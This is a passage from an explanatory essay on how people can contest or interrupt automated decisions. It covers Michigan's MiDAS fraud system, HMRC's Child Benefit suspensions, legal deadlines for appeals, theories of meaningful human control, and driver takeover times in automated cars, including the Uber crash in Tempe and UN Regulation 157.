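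The Michigan cases are easier because Cahoo's and Bauserman's benefits had already ended, so the state could wait without paying them any more. Bauserman's lawsuit cited a federal law that gives people 60 days to present evidence before a state collects this kind of debt from a tax refund. At an annual interest rate of 5 percent, waiting 60 days for $19,910 costs about $164, even if the person owes all of it. Some debtors might disappear in that time, but with an error rate as high as 93 percent, that risk seems unlikely to outweigh the harm of seizing refunds and wages from people who owed nothing.

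The inequality is a simplification, because the Court did not put numbers on its three factors and the risk of error depends heavily on what one counts. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for the reversal rate ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those that claimants had taken to the later stages of appeal. Similarly, HMRC expected its enquiries to affect less than 1 percent of Child Benefit recipients, but that figure is less reassuring given how many of those affected were eligible.

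It also treats each case as separate. A single faulty rule can produce thousands of wrong decisions at once, and the resulting appeals make everyone wait longer. The harm each person suffers while waiting can therefore grow with the number of errors, as probably happened in Michigan.

The inequality also treats a pound the same whether a poor family or the Treasury loses it, and it gives no weight to being heard for its own sake. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research in which people considered a procedure fairer if they had a legitimate way to contest the result.

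### Pausing a decision during a challenge

Suspensive effect means that an organisation does not carry out a challenged decision until the challenge is settled. It protects fewer people than a hearing for everyone, because somebody has to object first. It is the normal rule in German administrative law, with exceptions that include taxes and urgent police measures. An authority can also act immediately if it gives written reasons, but a court can then restore the pause. In France, a challenge normally leaves the decision in force, and the person must ask a judge for a temporary order suspending it, a form of interim relief, by showing urgency and serious doubt about the decision's legality.

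US states generally have to give ten days' notice before they cut someone's cover under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. If the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the cover usually continues until the hearing is decided, though the state may try to recover the cost if the person loses. A state that has evidence of probable fraud can shorten the notice to five days, but it must verify the evidence through a second source if possible. In the UK, HMRC's payroll records would be this kind of second source.

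A rule that paused collection during a protest would have let Bauserman keep his tax refund. It would have helped his fellow plaintiff Teddy Broe less, because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used and at first rejected his appeal as too late.

Interim relief came in Michigan in January 2017, more than three years after MiDAS began. A federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money from people it had accused during the MiDAS period until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state had agreed to the order. By then, Bauserman had already lost his refund and got it back.

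Suspending a decision helps only if the decision takes something away. When a bank refuses someone a loan, or an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's operation, suspending the refusal does not provide the money. People in this position need a fast answer to their challenge, or provisional approval of what they asked for.

### How long current law allows

Several laws set deadlines for answering people who contest decisions, including automated ones:

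| Law | What the person can request | Time allowed for an answer | Automatic pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Human intervention in a solely automated decision, and a chance to contest it | One month, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous | No |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Review of a decision such as the suspension of a worker's account | Two weeks | No |
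| Digital Services Act (EU) | Review of a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | No |
| Medicare Advantage rules (US), expedited appeal | Reconsideration of a refusal to cover care | 72 hours, with a possible extension of up to 14 days | Generally no |

Of the four, only the Medicare Advantage deadline depends on how waiting would affect the person. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. An ordinary appeal about care the patient has not yet received can take 30 days, but the plan must use a faster procedure if a doctor states that waiting that long could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

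The European deadlines barely reflect such differences. A delivery courier who loses access to an app on Monday may earn nothing for two weeks before the platform has to reply. The Platform Work Directive offers some earlier protection. A human must make the decision to suspend or close the account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

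The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, but a platform may act in a "timely" way and still be too late, for example if it restores a post about Saturday's demonstration the following Tuesday. If the user takes the dispute to an independent settlement body, that body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform does not have to accept the result.

Under the data protection regulation, people who dispute the accuracy of their personal data can require an organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks them. A claimant with a false travel record might in principle use this right to delay a decision based on it. But the right has exceptions, and it comes too late if the organisation has already stopped the payments.

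An organisation could also meet a one-month deadline for answering a challenge by saying that it was still looking into the matter, without correcting anything. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues for an impartial second look, with published timelines and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Published timelines would at least let people see how long a correction usually takes, information that HMRC could not give its own auditors.

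Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not pause the decision in the meantime.

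Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep the date of Article 86 but postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An organisation might therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation until those rules apply.

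### Abuse and delay

An automatic pause gives people a reason to challenge decisions that they know are correct. Thousands of the claimants whom HMRC suspended were ineligible, and each of them could have objected just to keep being paid. Even if everyone were honest, the number of challenges could be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warn that leaving the courts to handle appeals against decisions made at scale would overwhelm them.

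Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, expected that if governments could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying anything, and people in need would wait longer for help. This seems a real danger, and the inequality above does not include it because the harm falls on people who are not yet receiving payments.

Legislators have found ways to limit bad-faith challenges without abandoning the pause. Medicaid's rules let states seek repayment from people who lose. The Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from users who frequently make clearly unfounded ones. German authorities can act immediately in a particular case if they justify doing so. None of these measures works perfectly. Recovering money from a poor family, for instance, may be impossible or cause the hardship that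 the pause was meant to prevent.

HMRC can control much of the cost of a pause by reviewing challenges faster, which puts no extra pressure on the claimant. Paying a family with two children during a challenge costs about £90 if the review takes two weeks, but nearly £1,170 if it takes six months.

In Michigan, too few people challenged the decisions. A pause that depended on an appeal would have protected no one in the 62,784 penalised cases that went unappealed. To protect those people, the agency would have had to check its findings before acting on them and try another address when a questionnaire went unanswered.

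HMRC now keeps paying people for at least a month after it begins to suspect them, and so accepts some of the cost of waiting. Before it changed the procedure, it estimated that the travel data would save £366 million over five years. It still expected broadly the same long-term savings after the change, but had not yet recalculated them when the National Audit Office reported in June 2026.

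## Does meaningful human control require someone who can step in at the moment of action?

The Delft framework for contestable AI leaves urgent decisions to research on meaningful human control. In that research's best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being able to intervene when a system acts is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. They developed the account mainly for weapons but think it applies equally to automated decisions based on machine learning, so if they are right, it should work for a benefits office as well as for a car.

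### Why a person in the loop is not enough

A person in the loop may have a button but too little information to know when to press it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. This operator decides nothing important, even though the system can't act without the button press. People in the loop may also control a part of the process that matters less morally than another part, or misjudge what the system can do.

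These problems can occur without time pressure. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses an imaginary personnel executive, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant because an accredited software system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for trusting it and cannot see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski cites an argument that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination because he did not know enough about what he was deciding. Herbert operates an approval gate and faces no pressing deadline, but he does not control whether the company discriminates.

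Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that someone must always be present at the moment of action. Some scholars of autonomous weapons hold that a person has to make a decision shortly before each attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control can be distant in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand what such a weapon will do. In their view, a weapon of the kind available in 2018 would not have been under meaningful human control if it had started attacks unsupervised on a chaotic battlefield.

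### Tracking

The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help, recognise this as a strong reason to go outside, and still be unable to go, so the process that produces their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to whole systems of people, machines and rules. A driving system, for example, includes the driver, the car, the road signs and the traffic laws.

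They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watches Roger Federer win what looks like this year's Wimbledon final. Rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final instead. Federer goes on to win this year too. The viewer's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

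A system that meets the tracking condition has to pass the same sort of test. If a reason R counts in favour of an action A, then:

if R held, the system would do A

if R did not hold, the system would not do A

Under the test, the information that people and machines use must change when the relevant facts change, and the system's behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons change. For example, a weapon system should detect whether children are near a target and call off the attack if their presence gives the commander a reason to do so.

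A system can be accurate without tracking the right thing. In one well-known example, researchers trained software to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software learned to identify wolves by the snow. It did well on similar photographs, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To find out whether a system tracks a reason, one therefore has to ask how it would behave in a range of other circumstances. The system doesn't have to be perfect, and how reliable it needs to be depends on its purpose.

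Designers can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. If an automated vehicle cannot deal safely with cyclists, giving it a separate lane removes the situations in which it would fail.

### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

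The idea comes from cases in which a person is responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a collision, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people and machines. Their example is an airliner's collision avoidance system, which steers the aircraft away from others nearby. Pilots can override the system, but normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. Much of a pilot's responsibility therefore falls before the flight, when the pilot should check, or have somebody else check, whether the system will allow the right response in an emergency. If the pilot did this properly and the aircraft still crashed, responsibility may lie with designers, inspectors or mechanics. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

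The same person must both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. If programmers know the limits but assume that commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody both understands the danger and feels obliged to act on it. The condition is partly meant to prevent harm by requiring somebody who is able and motivated to act before things go wrong.

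### Near and distant reasons

The 2018 account leaves open which reasons a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort reasons by how closely they bear on behaviour. A proximal reason is simple and close to the action, such as the intention to brake now. A distal reason is more general and usually more remote in time, such as the plan to arrive safely. Laws and social values are more distal still. A single right turn may serve a driver's intentions to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

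Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the automation can drive. In 2016, a driver died when a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The driver was supposed to stay alert and ready to take over. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But he also wanted to reach his destination alive, and the car was bad at responding to that. It detected neither the lorry nor that the driver was in no state to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have slowed and stopped in the emergency lane after he failed to react to repeated warnings.

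This change would have made the car more automated but, on their account, would also have increased human control. The person at the wheel had full power to override the car when the crash happened, so being able to intervene was not enough.

The distinction allows the concept to apply to decisions made at any speed. No driver can approve emergency braking in time, but the brakes can still respond to the driver's general wish to arrive safely and to limits that engineers and regulators set years earlier. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist fails the tracking test, because the reason that was supposed to justify braking is absent. One can also test whether a benefits agency's decision, which may take weeks to carry out, responds to the purposes of the law.

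Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also imagine somebody on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with a delay of about 14 minutes. The delay does not change which reasons are proximal and which are distal, so the scale does not show whether anybody has time to act on them. If the vehicle will reach a crater in five minutes, an instruction to turn will arrive too late, and only a limit set in advance, such as keeping away from steep edges, can help.

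#### When reasons conflict

A system may have to choose between a person's immediate wishes and more general reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules as an example of how a designer could settle this:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home in thick fog. The car lets her, but steers around a wreck she has not seen, because hitting it would conflict with her plan to get home safely. In another, John is tired and wants to drive past the same accident. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help the victims, because the law on rescue ranks above his plans.

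These rules favour safety and law over individual freedom, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other designers might reasonably choose differently. John's story also shows that control by society can leave the person in the car with less control. If the car had mistaken an empty parked vehicle for an accident, John could not have corrected it on the spot. He could only have complained afterwards, like a benefits claimant whose payments have already stopped.

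### Turning the conditions into requirements

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build directly, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, looked for more concrete properties that a system under such control should have. The 13 researchers, from fields including engineering, philosophy and design, developed these properties through discussion, not by testing systems. They illustrated the properties with two cases that differ in how much time people have. The first is a partly automated car. The second is software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews by their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

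The table gives the four properties with simple illustrations of what each might mean in these cases.

| Property | Partly automated car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit set of morally significant situations in which it may operate, and stays within them | Engineers specify which encounters with pedestrians the car may handle alone | The employer specifies which jobs the software may assess and what it must not infer from a face |
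| People and software have appropriate and compatible representations | The driver can tell what the car has detected and who is steering | The employer and the software's designers mean the same thing by "willing to learn" |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Nobody blames a driver for missing a takeover that was impossible in the time | Nobody blames a recruiter for scores that the recruiter could not examine or change |
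| Explicit links connect the software's actions to the actions of people aware of their moral responsibility | Records show who approved the braking settings | Records show who chose the pass mark |

The first property extends a concept from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and weather conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify the relevant values and social norms too.

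The third property has the clearest implications for time. A caseworker who gets ten minutes to do an hour's work may have full authority to reverse a decision but lack the ability to judge it. The agency then has to give the caseworker more time or accept that responsibility lies with whoever set the target.

Another practical approach is variable autonomy, which Leila Methnani and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to achieve meaningful human control. A system with variable autonomy can operate more or less independently as circumstances change. Benefits software might process a change of address by itself, for example, but pass a case to a caseworker when two records contradict each other. This transfer is easy because the payment can continue while the case waits. The same design may fail in a car, because traffic keeps moving while the driver takes back control.

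People can also vary the kind of control they use. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises three policies that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini have described for weapons: confining a system to limits set in advance, keeping every critical event under human control, or monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini later proposed if-then rules that choose the type of human control according to what the system is doing, where and how. An agency could write similar rules, such as requiring a caseworker's approval before any decision that stops a family's income.

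Calvert's paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics* sets out principles and a framework for applying meaningful human control to any autonomous system. He derived the principles by reviewing work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, and by comparing meaningful human control with related concepts. The framework divides a system into components and connects them to people and organisations at different distances from the technology. A narrower analysis can miss much of the control that people have. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for weapons because it concentrates on the operator and leaves out the influence of governments and society.

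Calvert intends the framework to work in every field, but chose the review's three fields because they were critical to safety. The review is therefore weaker evidence that the framework suits welfare or credit decisions, where the harm is usually financial and the people affected can often appeal.

### A benefits system, step by step

The invented agency has 29 days to correct its mistake before a claimant's payments stop on 1 April. In this example, the benefit is only for residents, and the software checks flight records to find people who have moved abroad, as HMRC did.

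An assessor would first decide which reasons matter. The law gives the agency a distal reason to pay residents but not people who have left. The agency may also have a reason to avoid leaving eligible families without money while it investigates.

The assessor can then turn the law's purpose into a test:

if the claimant had moved abroad, the system would stop the payments

if the claimant still lived in the country, the system would not stop them

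A parent who flies out and returns by ferry fails the second line because the software responds to departures by air, much as the wolf classifier responded to snow.

The system also includes the agency's staff, who could correct the software's mistake. A caseworker who looked at payroll records might notice that the parent was still working in the country and cancel the stop before 1 April. The system as a whole would then respond correctly. But if the caseworker approved every match after a quick glance, the payments would stop just as they would without review.

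The assessor could then turn to the reason to avoid hardship and ask whether the agency would act differently if stopping the money were likely to get the family evicted. If it would treat every family the same way, it does not track that reason, however accurate its records are.

For tracing, the assessor would list the people involved and ask what each one understands. An engineer may know that the data leave out ferries but expect caseworkers to catch the mistakes. The caseworkers may accept responsibility for their decisions but believe that the travel records are complete. Then nobody meets both demands, understanding the system's limits and accepting responsibility for the decisions. The agency could fix this by telling caseworkers about the missing ferries and giving them the time and authority to act on what they know.

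The assessment finds a lack of control even though the agency had 29 days and an approval step. It also suggests remedies, such as better data, that do not require anyone to intervene faster. Michigan's MiDAS system would fail the test more obviously, because an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud whether or not the person intended to deceive.

#### What the conditions leave out

Neither condition sets a deadline, so anyone applying the tracking condition has to specify how soon the system must respond. HMRC eventually restored payments to thousands of eligible families, so over several months its procedure did respond to where people lived, though it often had not done so on the day the payments stopped. In the benefits case, it would be sensible to require a response before the family suffers harm that back payments cannot repair.

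The claimant also has no standing under either condition. Neither requires the agency to tell claimants about a decision, hear their evidence or answer their objections. The agency considers a claimant's reasons only if somebody has decided they are relevant. Tracing refers to the legitimate moral reactions of other people, but it only requires somebody involved in the system to be aware of them. An agency with accurate records and well-informed officials could meet both conditions without ever contacting a claimant.

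A system can be under meaningful human control and still be used unjustly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because an unlawful attack will bring a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. By the same logic, officials who deliberately cut off eligible families would be in control of their system. This seems the right result if the aim is to identify who is responsible, but it does not help the families. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

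In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use meaningful human control to develop an account of AI agents that people oversee mainly by setting limits in advance. They say the person in charge of an agent must answer to the people it affects, who have the power to demand a justification. They distinguish this power from the ability to inspect the system's records. Records may show what went wrong, but affected people cannot contest it unless they have the resources to do so and institutions recognise their right to. The paper treats these resources and this recognition as conditions that others must secure.

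Work on contestability supplies this part. A right to challenge would also help the agency meet the tracking condition, because the claimant may be the only person who has the ferry ticket.

### One term, several requirements

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics find meaningful human control ill-defined, and the differences between definitions have practical consequences. Liu and Xu would let AI make low-risk decisions alone, but in high-risk operations, such as those involving surgical robots or autonomous weapons, they want AI only to support people, who make the final decision. Emergency braking is surely high-risk too, so their rule, taken literally, would make a car wait for its driver's approval before braking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would instead ask what the braking system responds to and who understands it. A law that required only "meaningful human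 control" might therefore permit or forbid such a car, depending on the definition.

Kozlovski defends some of the vagueness. The tracing condition does not specify how well somebody must understand a system, which Kozlovski regards as a deliberate choice that lets designers adapt it to different settings. A caseworker may benefit more from knowing that flight records omit ferries than from knowing how the matching algorithm works, while a software engineer needs to know both. This flexibility is reasonable in a philosophical theory, but a regulator who wants to enforce the condition has to say what each person must know.

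### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track. Two people who accept their theory can still disagree about whether a benefits system is under control, because one prioritizes preventing fraud and the other prioritizes protecting families.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is a person's own ground for acting, even if mistaken. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but may have no normative reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons largely as intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind meaningful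 human control depends on them. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on a strong desire but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

The benefits case supports this view. A caseworker who believes a claimant has emigrated has a motivating reason to stop the payments. If the claimant still lives in the country, stopping the payments is a mistake, even if the system does exactly what the caseworker wants.

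However, Veluwenkamp's reading makes it harder to say who is responsible. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons apply to everyone. If stopping a payment would cause needless suffering, then the engineer, the caseworker and the minister all have the same reason to prevent it. The fact that a system tracks this reason does not single out any of them. Veluwenkamp considers three solutions:

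- Reject moral theories on which every reason applies to everyone. This would be a high price for a theory of control.
- Return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person. The concept would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility on which it rests.
- Use tracking only to judge how a system behaves, and leave it to tracing to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp finds this the most plausible.

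Baum and colleagues reply that reasons can belong to particular people because of their roles. A research supervisor has a special reason to make time for her own students, even if everyone has some reason to want students to do well. An AI agent that manages her diary would track the reasons she has as a supervisor, which makes her answerable for the agent.

This reply works well for one person with an assistant. Baum and colleagues say their account would need further work to cover several people who share oversight, or an institution in charge of a system. A benefits agency involves both, so Veluwenkamp's third solution seems easier to apply there.

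Kozlovski raises the separate problem that the relevant reasons may not favor any single action. For example, an agency that keeps paying people during an investigation protects eligible families but loses money to ineligible ones. Officials might know all the facts and still find neither continuing nor stopping payments clearly better. The tracking condition cannot determine which policy the system should follow, so somebody has to choose one and answer for the choice.

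### Control in name only

If control does not require anyone to intervene, an organisation might claim to have it after doing very little. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio raise this worry about an older idea from engineering, on which a driver might count as in control just by choosing the destination. They warn that this idea would count people as in control even when they hold "very loose reins". Their own account is stricter, because it requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons in practice and somebody to understand the system and accept responsibility.

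Baum and colleagues accept that documenting limits and inspecting systems regularly can also be done for show, satisfying regulators without changing what a system does. They recommend recording the reasons for each limit and inspecting patterns of behaviour over time. They would also hold the person in charge answerable for harm, whether or not that person was at fault. They say these measures make false control easier to recognise but do not rule it out.

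The tracking condition is a better defence than paperwork because people can test it. Before any real payments stopped, an agency could run its software on the records of parents who flew out and came home by ferry, and see whether it marked them as absent. It could also change one of its limits and check whether the decisions changed, since if they stayed the same, the software was not applying the limit.

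Such tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of. An agency that had never considered ferries would not have tested for them, so its software would have passed every test and still stopped the wrong people's payments. A caseworker or claimant who can interrupt the decision may then be the only protection left. Meaningful human control does not always require such a person, but it is much harder to achieve without one in situations that the system's designers did not foresee.

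## How quickly can a person take over from a machine or veto it?

A person's ability to interrupt a machine protects others only if there is time to use it. As in the nuclear engineers' method, the time left after any delay must exceed the time the person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. In a car, the delay is the time the system takes to detect a problem and raise an alarm, plus any lag before the car's controls respond. Researchers on automated driving usually measure the time from the alarm until the car hits something or reaches a limit of its automation, which they call the "time budget".

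Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second, when its sensors pick up a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. At that speed it would reach the lorry in 5.5 seconds, but it also needs room to stop. If it brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²):

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 36.1² ÷ 16 ≈ 81 m

The car covers the other 119 metres in 3.3 seconds. If the software takes half a second to recognise the lorry and sound an alarm, the driver has 2.8 seconds to look up, understand the situation, decide to brake and press the pedal. A driver who needs 3.5 seconds will hit the lorry at about 73 km/h.

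### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from an alarm or a visible danger to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average takeover times for 520 groups or conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

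Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds at high urgency (usually a time budget of eight seconds or less), 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they averaged nearly 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare first check their mirrors or adjust their seats. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one. Although the meta-analysis measured only speed, several of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too violently.

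In studies that directly compared drivers with and without a handheld device such as a phone, holding one added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time. A car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres in those 1.33 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alarm, though few studies tested this. They also took over one second faster the second time they had to. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the averages probably underestimate how long real drivers would take, since many will face their first emergency takeover without practice.

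Nearly all the experiments used simulators. Participants who know they cannot get hurt may feel less need to hurry, but they may also be unusually ready for something to go wrong. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact response times.

Most of this research concerned emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, looked instead at routine handovers, such as those before a car leaves a motorway. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them to take back control. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the simulated speed was 70 mph and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers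 who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

The slowest driver was in no danger and might have responded much faster in an emergency. But a car that makes a non-urgent request may have to keep driving for half a minute before the driver takes over.

### Why the average misleads

If 99 out of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and one takes 25 seconds, the average is about 2.7 seconds, much the same as in the meta-analysis. If all 100 drivers took four seconds with a different alarm, its average would be worse. But if drivers have seven seconds to take over, they all do so in time with the second alarm, while one in 100 crashes with the first.

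Based on their own results, Eriksson and Stanton also advised designers to consider the whole range of takeover times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton release *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

The published averages also leave out some of the most dangerous cases, because participants who never reacted had no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages tended to have a wider spread, so an average gives some idea of how slow the slowest drivers are. It is much less informative about very rare events, such as a driver falling asleep, which may cause many of the crashes. For this reason they declined to recommend a safe time budget. Earlier reviews had been less cautious, with one describing anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver and another describing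 ten seconds as adequate.

Zhang and colleagues doubted that new kinds of alarm would make much difference. They recommended giving drivers more time by using longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles.

### A supervisor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez supervised from behind the wheel.

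The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point in case a false alarm caused a violent manoeuvre, so the alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took more than three times that long, on average, to take over. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

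Vasquez was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. A supervisor who had been watching the road might well have seen Herzberg and stopped in time. But this depended on one person paying constant attention to a machine that seldom needed help. The Safety Board criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the well-known tendency of people in this position to lose concentration. Uber had earlier removed a second employee from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road.

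Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that responsibility match a person's ability to control a system. This requirement does not excuse looking at a phone, but it suggests that Uber shared the responsibility, because it had made the supervisor the main safeguard but gave her no usable warning.

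### Rules for drivers who do not respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what an automated car must do if its driver fails to take over. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver does not have to watch the road but must be available to take over. When the driver needs to do so, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally brings the car to a stop.

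The table applies the regulation's timings to a car that stays at 130 km/h until it begins to brake.

| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The driver gets a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car's screens stop showing films or other entertainment | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
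| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car begins to slow down | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | The car comes to a stop, braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand to take over early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre ahead. After a severe failure, the car may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

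Ten seconds is too long to wait for a driver when a lorry is 200 metres away, so the regulation makes the system responsible for avoiding such collisions. This is safer because the car can brake earlier and more gently. If it starts braking half a second after detecting the lorry, it needs to slow at only 3.6 m/s², which is below the limit that normally applies to a minimum risk manoeuvre. If it waits another 2.72 seconds for an average driver, it needs to slow at 7.8 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

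The regulation also requires the car to check, before anything goes wrong, for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Vasquez's car had no comparable safeguard. However, the car automatically switches off entertainment only on its own screens, so a driver may still be holding a phone.

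A driver can normally override the system by steering or braking, but the car may weaken or ignore an input that the software predicts would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay handing over control until the danger has passed. This could prevent a startled driver from swerving into another car, but it could also stop a driver from cancelling a manoeuvre when the software has falsely detected a danger.

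Regulation 157 makes a late response less dangerous by requiring the car to stop if nobody responds. How quickly the driver responds then matters less than whether stopping is safe. Stopping on the hard shoulder usually is, but the regulation also allows the car to stop in its own lane if it cannot safely reach a better place. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes as they bring the car to a stop, which should make stops in moving traffic less common.

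China takes a similar approach in a mandatory standard it published in July 2026. The standard covers cars that drive themselves but may need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that these cars must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not respond. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later.

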